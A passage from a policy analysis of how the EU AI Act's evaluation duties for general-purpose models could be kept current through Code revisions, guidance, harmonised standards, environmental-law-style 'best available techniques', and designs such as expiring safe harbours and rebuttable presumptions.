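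Implementing acts could go further. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), Article 56(9) says the Commission may adopt common rules if experts cannot finish a code or if the finished code proves inadequate. These rules could cover Article 55, including evaluation methods. But the Commission judged the Code adequate in August 2025. It must keep monitoring the Code and could change its mind, though it would then be rejecting a text it had encouraged companies to sign.

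Article 92 also provides for an implementing act on how the AI Office runs its own evaluations, including how it chooses outside experts. This does not let the Commission prescribe a provider's method.

### Revising the Code and interpreting it

According to *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025), thirteen experts led the drafting of the Code, and more than 1,000 participants contributed over eleven months. The Code fills the gap until slower formal standards arrive, but EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, noted that even the Code missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. The final text came out ten weeks late.

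The official assessment adds little time. It took three weeks for the Code and four for a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. The labelling code came out on 10 June 2026 and the Commission judged it adequate on 8 July, according to Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content*. A revision of Appendix 3 alone might therefore take a few months if the drafters consulted fewer people.

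Nobody has to start a review of the Code by a particular date. Under Article 56(8), the AI Office must encourage and facilitate the review of codes "as appropriate", in particular in light of emerging standards. In their statement in the Future of Life Institute edition, the chairs asked the Commission to present an updating mechanism together with the Code, and Prović, who works at the AI Office, also called for regular and predictable updates. It is unclear whether a review was under way by December 2026. Press coverage up to September mentions none, but the Office could prepare a review without announcing it. The chairs suggested a two-year cycle, which would put the first review in July 2027.

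A revised Code would still be voluntary. A company that disliked a stricter Appendix 3 could refuse to sign the new version and try to show compliance another way. Drafters would have to weigh this risk when deciding how demanding to make the text.

Measure 1.3 requires signatories to keep their safety frameworks at least state of the art, reassess them every 12 months or sooner, and record each change and the reason for it. This process is quick, but it leaves Larkfield to decide whether its own method is out of date.

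The AI Office can also issue guidance without reopening the Code. The Commission consulted on guidelines for providers of general-purpose models in April 2025 and published them that July. The European Commission report of October 2026 on risk responsibility covers a single commitment in more detail. It interprets the commitment's text by its wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a checklist. A similar report on elicitation could explain, for example, when one attempt per task is plainly too few.

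Guidance can't create a duty that the law doesn't contain, and judges may interpret the Act differently from the guidance. It also works only if officials keep producing it. According to Arab48, Commissioner Virkkunen defended the Act's ability to keep up with technological change, citing the scientific panel's advice. The panel can help the Office notice a better method, but the Office still has to turn that advice into something providers can follow.

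Documents from technical bodies are not binding in the EU. NIST's benchmark practices were still a draft six months after their release. The international evaluation network completed its first best-practice document about 20 months after its members first met in November 2024, partly because ten members had to agree. The Code's recitals say signatories "may be able to rely on international standards", but a NIST draft or a guide by ten governments might not qualify, since the term usually refers to standards published by bodies such as ISO.

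### Harmonised standards arrive late

A harmonised standard has the strongest effect, because a provider that follows it is presumed to comply. The Commission first sends a request to the European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC. Their technical committee writes a draft, national standards bodies comment and vote, and the Commission checks the result. The presumption begins only when the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The process typically takes about three years.

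The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023 and set a deadline of 30 April 2025. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues found in early 2026 that the standards that companies needed still lacked the Commission's approval. In July 2026, about 15 months after the deadline, legislators cited the delay as a reason to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. Systems in sensitive areas such as employment now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, instead of 2 August 2026. AI in products that already fall under EU safety law has until 2 August 2028.

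There is no clear sign that the Commission has requested a standard for general-purpose models. It invited feedback on a draft request until 11 February 2025 (European Commission), and the request cites the presumption for high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment added a duty to request further standards, again only for high-risk systems. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* gives the expected date for standards as "August 2027 or later". If the Commission sent a request in January 2027 and the work took three years, the standard would arrive in 2030.

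As a fallback, Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, with the same presumption of compliance, but only after it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something unsuitable. An early request with a short deadline would therefore be useful even if the Commission expected the standards bodies to miss the deadline.

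Rules on record-keeping could tolerate that delay, but a token budget fixed in 2027 would be of little use by 2030.

### Best available techniques in environmental law

EU environmental regulators have worked with a similar phrase for decades. Under the Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010, about 50,000 large installations, such as power stations and refineries, need a permit based on "best available techniques". The Directive defines "best" by how well a technique protects the environment. "Available" means operators can use the technique on an industrial scale at a reasonable cost, so a laboratory prototype doesn't count. The Code's definition of the state of the art refers to the forefront of research and has no comparable limit.

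A Commission bureau in Seville convenes experts from governments, industry and environmental groups to turn the phrase into numbers. Operators of selected plants fill in questionnaires about their emissions and equipment. The bureau drafts a long reference document, and the experts comment on it and meet to settle the emission ranges. After a committee of member states votes, the Commission adopts the main conclusions in an implementing act. National authorities then have four years to update permits and ensure that installations comply.

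For example, the 2017 conclusions for large combustion plants set a range for nitrogen oxides of 65 to 150 milligrams per cubic metre, averaged over a year, for one common type of existing coal-fired boiler. An operator may use any technique that meets the limit in its permit. Authorities can allow higher emissions if compliance would cost far more than the environmental benefit is worth, but they must publish their reasons.

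The Commission aims to revise each reference document within eight years. The first one for large combustion plants came out in 2006. Its revision began in 2011 and led to the conclusions of August 2017. Plants had until August 2021 to meet them, ten years after the revision began. In January 2021, the EU's General Court annulled the conclusions because the committee had voted under the wrong rules. The court left them in force temporarily, and the Commission adopted them again that November.

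Critics also object to industry's influence. In 2015 Greenpeace counted just over half of the working group on combustion plants as employees of regulated companies or their lobby groups. Industry's control of the data may matter more than its number of seats. Suppose five plants emit 60, 80, 100, 140 and 200 milligrams, and the experts base the range on the three cleanest plants they know of. With complete data, the range is 60 to 100. If the owners of the two cleanest plants don't submit their figures, the range becomes 100 to 200, even though every figure in the document is correct.

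Authorities could also weaken the result by setting permit limits at the lenient end of the range, and many did. A 2024 revision of the Directive therefore requires them to set the strictest limit the installation can achieve within the range.

### What AI regulators could copy

The same arrangement would suit AI evaluation, with an open duty in law, numbers in dated conclusions, and evaluators free to choose a technique. Evaluation methods have no emissions to measure, but the AI Office could publish the range of scores that sound methods get with an open-weight reference model, and accept any harness that reaches at least the bottom of that range with the same model.

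The requirement to publish reasons for exceptions would also carry over. If the Office accepted a weaker method from a small company, competitors and researchers could see why.

AI would need a shorter timetable. Power stations get four years partly because operators must order and install expensive equipment, whereas a provider can usually adopt a published harness within weeks. A cycle for AI might allow two months to collect logs and run comparisons, one month for comments and a decision, and two months for providers to adapt. That adds up to five months, which is just short enough for benchmarks that last eight months. The Office would have to issue guidance rather than a delegated act to work that fast, because the objection period for a delegated act alone takes at least three months unless Parliament and the Council waive it.

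AI measurements are also less stable. A milligram of nitrogen oxide is the same in 2006 and 2021, but a score of 60 per cent means less once models have seen the tasks in training. With thousands of plants, experts can compare many figures and notice an odd one. If only a dozen AI companies hold useful data, one company's omission could change the whole range, and readers might guess which company supplied each result even without names.

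### Rules that expire or give way

A regulator can design a concrete rule so that delays do less harm. The designs below differ mainly in what happens when officials do nothing.

| Design | If officials do nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open duty with a dated annex | The old annex stays, and so does the open duty | Providers may treat the annex as sufficient |
| Safe harbour with an expiry date | Protection ends and the open duty applies | Careful providers lose certainty |
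| Rebuttable presumption | The old method counts until someone shows a better one | Comparing methods takes work |
| Automatic suspension at saturation | The benchmark leaves the list | Someone must measure saturation |

A dated annex would leave Article 55 as it is and list the methods that officials consider adequate on a given day. It would make the Commission's case against a provider easier, because the annex in force on the day of the test would be evidence of what people in the field knew at the time. Adding an annex to the Act would require a new legal power, but the AI Office could publish much the same list as guidance now.

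A safe harbour is a promise that a company won't be punished if it follows a specified method. Suppose the Office promised not to seek fines against providers that started their tests before October and met the minimum practices it published in January 2027. For nine months, Larkfield would know exactly what to do. The promise should cover only fines, so that the Commission can still act if a model turns out to be dangerous. From October, providers using the old method wouldn't automatically be in breach, but they would have to defend it under Article 55.

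A slow approval process would waste most of the benefit. If a method stays useful for eight months after researchers propose it, and the Office needs five months to approve it, providers get only three months of protection while the test is still informative. An expiry date has little effect if renewal is automatic. The Commission's own power to adopt delegated acts lasts five years, but is extended for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects. If safe harbours renewed the same way, an outdated method could survive because nobody had time to review it. Officials should have to renew each safe harbour by an express decision, supported by current test results.

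A rebuttable presumption does not need an end date. Under such a presumption, the law treats a provider that follows the official method as compliant, but the provider can use another method if it shows that the alternative is at least as good. Article 41 already treats common specifications this way, and a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission should also be able to rebut the presumption by showing that a published method reveals substantially more about the provider's model than the official one does. If it succeeds, requiring the provider to run a new test would be fairer than fining it.

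Officials would have to specify how close results must be to count as "equivalent". Suppose the official method scores 61 per cent on 200 tasks with a reference model and Larkfield's scores 58. If the two results vary independently, a gap of nearly 10 points could arise by chance, so these scores don't show which method is better. To estimate the gap to within 5 points, evaluators would need about 740 tasks. Running both methods on the same tasks usually reduces that number.

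Automatic suspension suits benchmarks. If saturation only triggered a review, the benchmark could stay on the list for another eight months while experts discussed it. Suspension avoids this delay, but someone has to find out that a model has passed the limit. Providers have no reason to publish high scores for hacking ability, so the AI Office would need to run the listed benchmarks on new models itself. It could use a similar trigger for elicitation, for instance by suspending the official method once a verified public method scores ten points higher on the reference model.

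These designs work better together. A presumption lets a good provider move ahead of the official method at any time. An expiry date prevents slower providers from relying on that method for years, and suspension helps when a benchmark fails earlier than expected.

### Who holds the pen

Companies that build leading models know more than anyone else about testing them, so a standard written without them would probably be worse. But they would also gain from lenient requirements. The Code already defines best practice by what providers accept. If providers also wrote the guidance on the state of the art, they would control both the best-practice and state-of-the-art levels.

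Formal standards bodies don't remove this problem. Prović notes that they usually allow little public input and that participation fees can exclude smaller organisations. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, found in 2025 that more than half the members of the European committee writing AI standards came from companies or consultancies. The committee's standards can have considerable legal weight, since the Court of Justice held in its 2016 James Elliott judgment that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law.

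Prović prefers the Code's approach, in which independent chairs weighed comments from a much wider group. She works for the AI Office, so she is not a neutral judge of that approach, though she acknowledges that such participation can become tokenistic. A large company also has the resources to comment on every draft, while a university group may manage only one.

Companies can also use their influence to make a standard stricter. A leading provider might support requiring at least 100 attempts per task and three outside evaluators because it already does this and a new competitor couldn't afford to. Officials should therefore ask what they would learn about a model from each requirement, rather than assume that the most expensive proposal is the safest.

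Having the AI Office write the standard would create a different risk. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues point out that the Office is part of the Commission and has no legal autonomy. Prović mentions pressure from the American government and companies' threats to delay European releases. The Commission's political leadership could weaken a list of required tests to settle a trade dispute, even if no company had helped write the list.

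Separating the tasks could limit these risks. Providers would supply the data, independent evaluators would compare methods on a reference model and draft the text, and the AI Office would decide. The Office should request complete logs instead of inviting companies to submit examples, because voluntary data would allow the same selective reporting as in the power station example. It should also publish who proposed each number and why it chose the final one. If Larkfield suggested 10 attempts and the evaluators suggested 50, readers could check whether the logs supported the Office's choice.

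The drafters would have to disclose recent employers, clients and shareholdings. Banning anyone who had ever worked for a provider would be too strict, since it would exclude many of the people who know how to run these tests. Banning current financial ties, and requiring a waiting period after leaving a provider, would make it easier to find drafters. But providers could still hire the drafters afterwards, and a drafter who hopes for such a job may be reluctant to propose a test that would delay a release.
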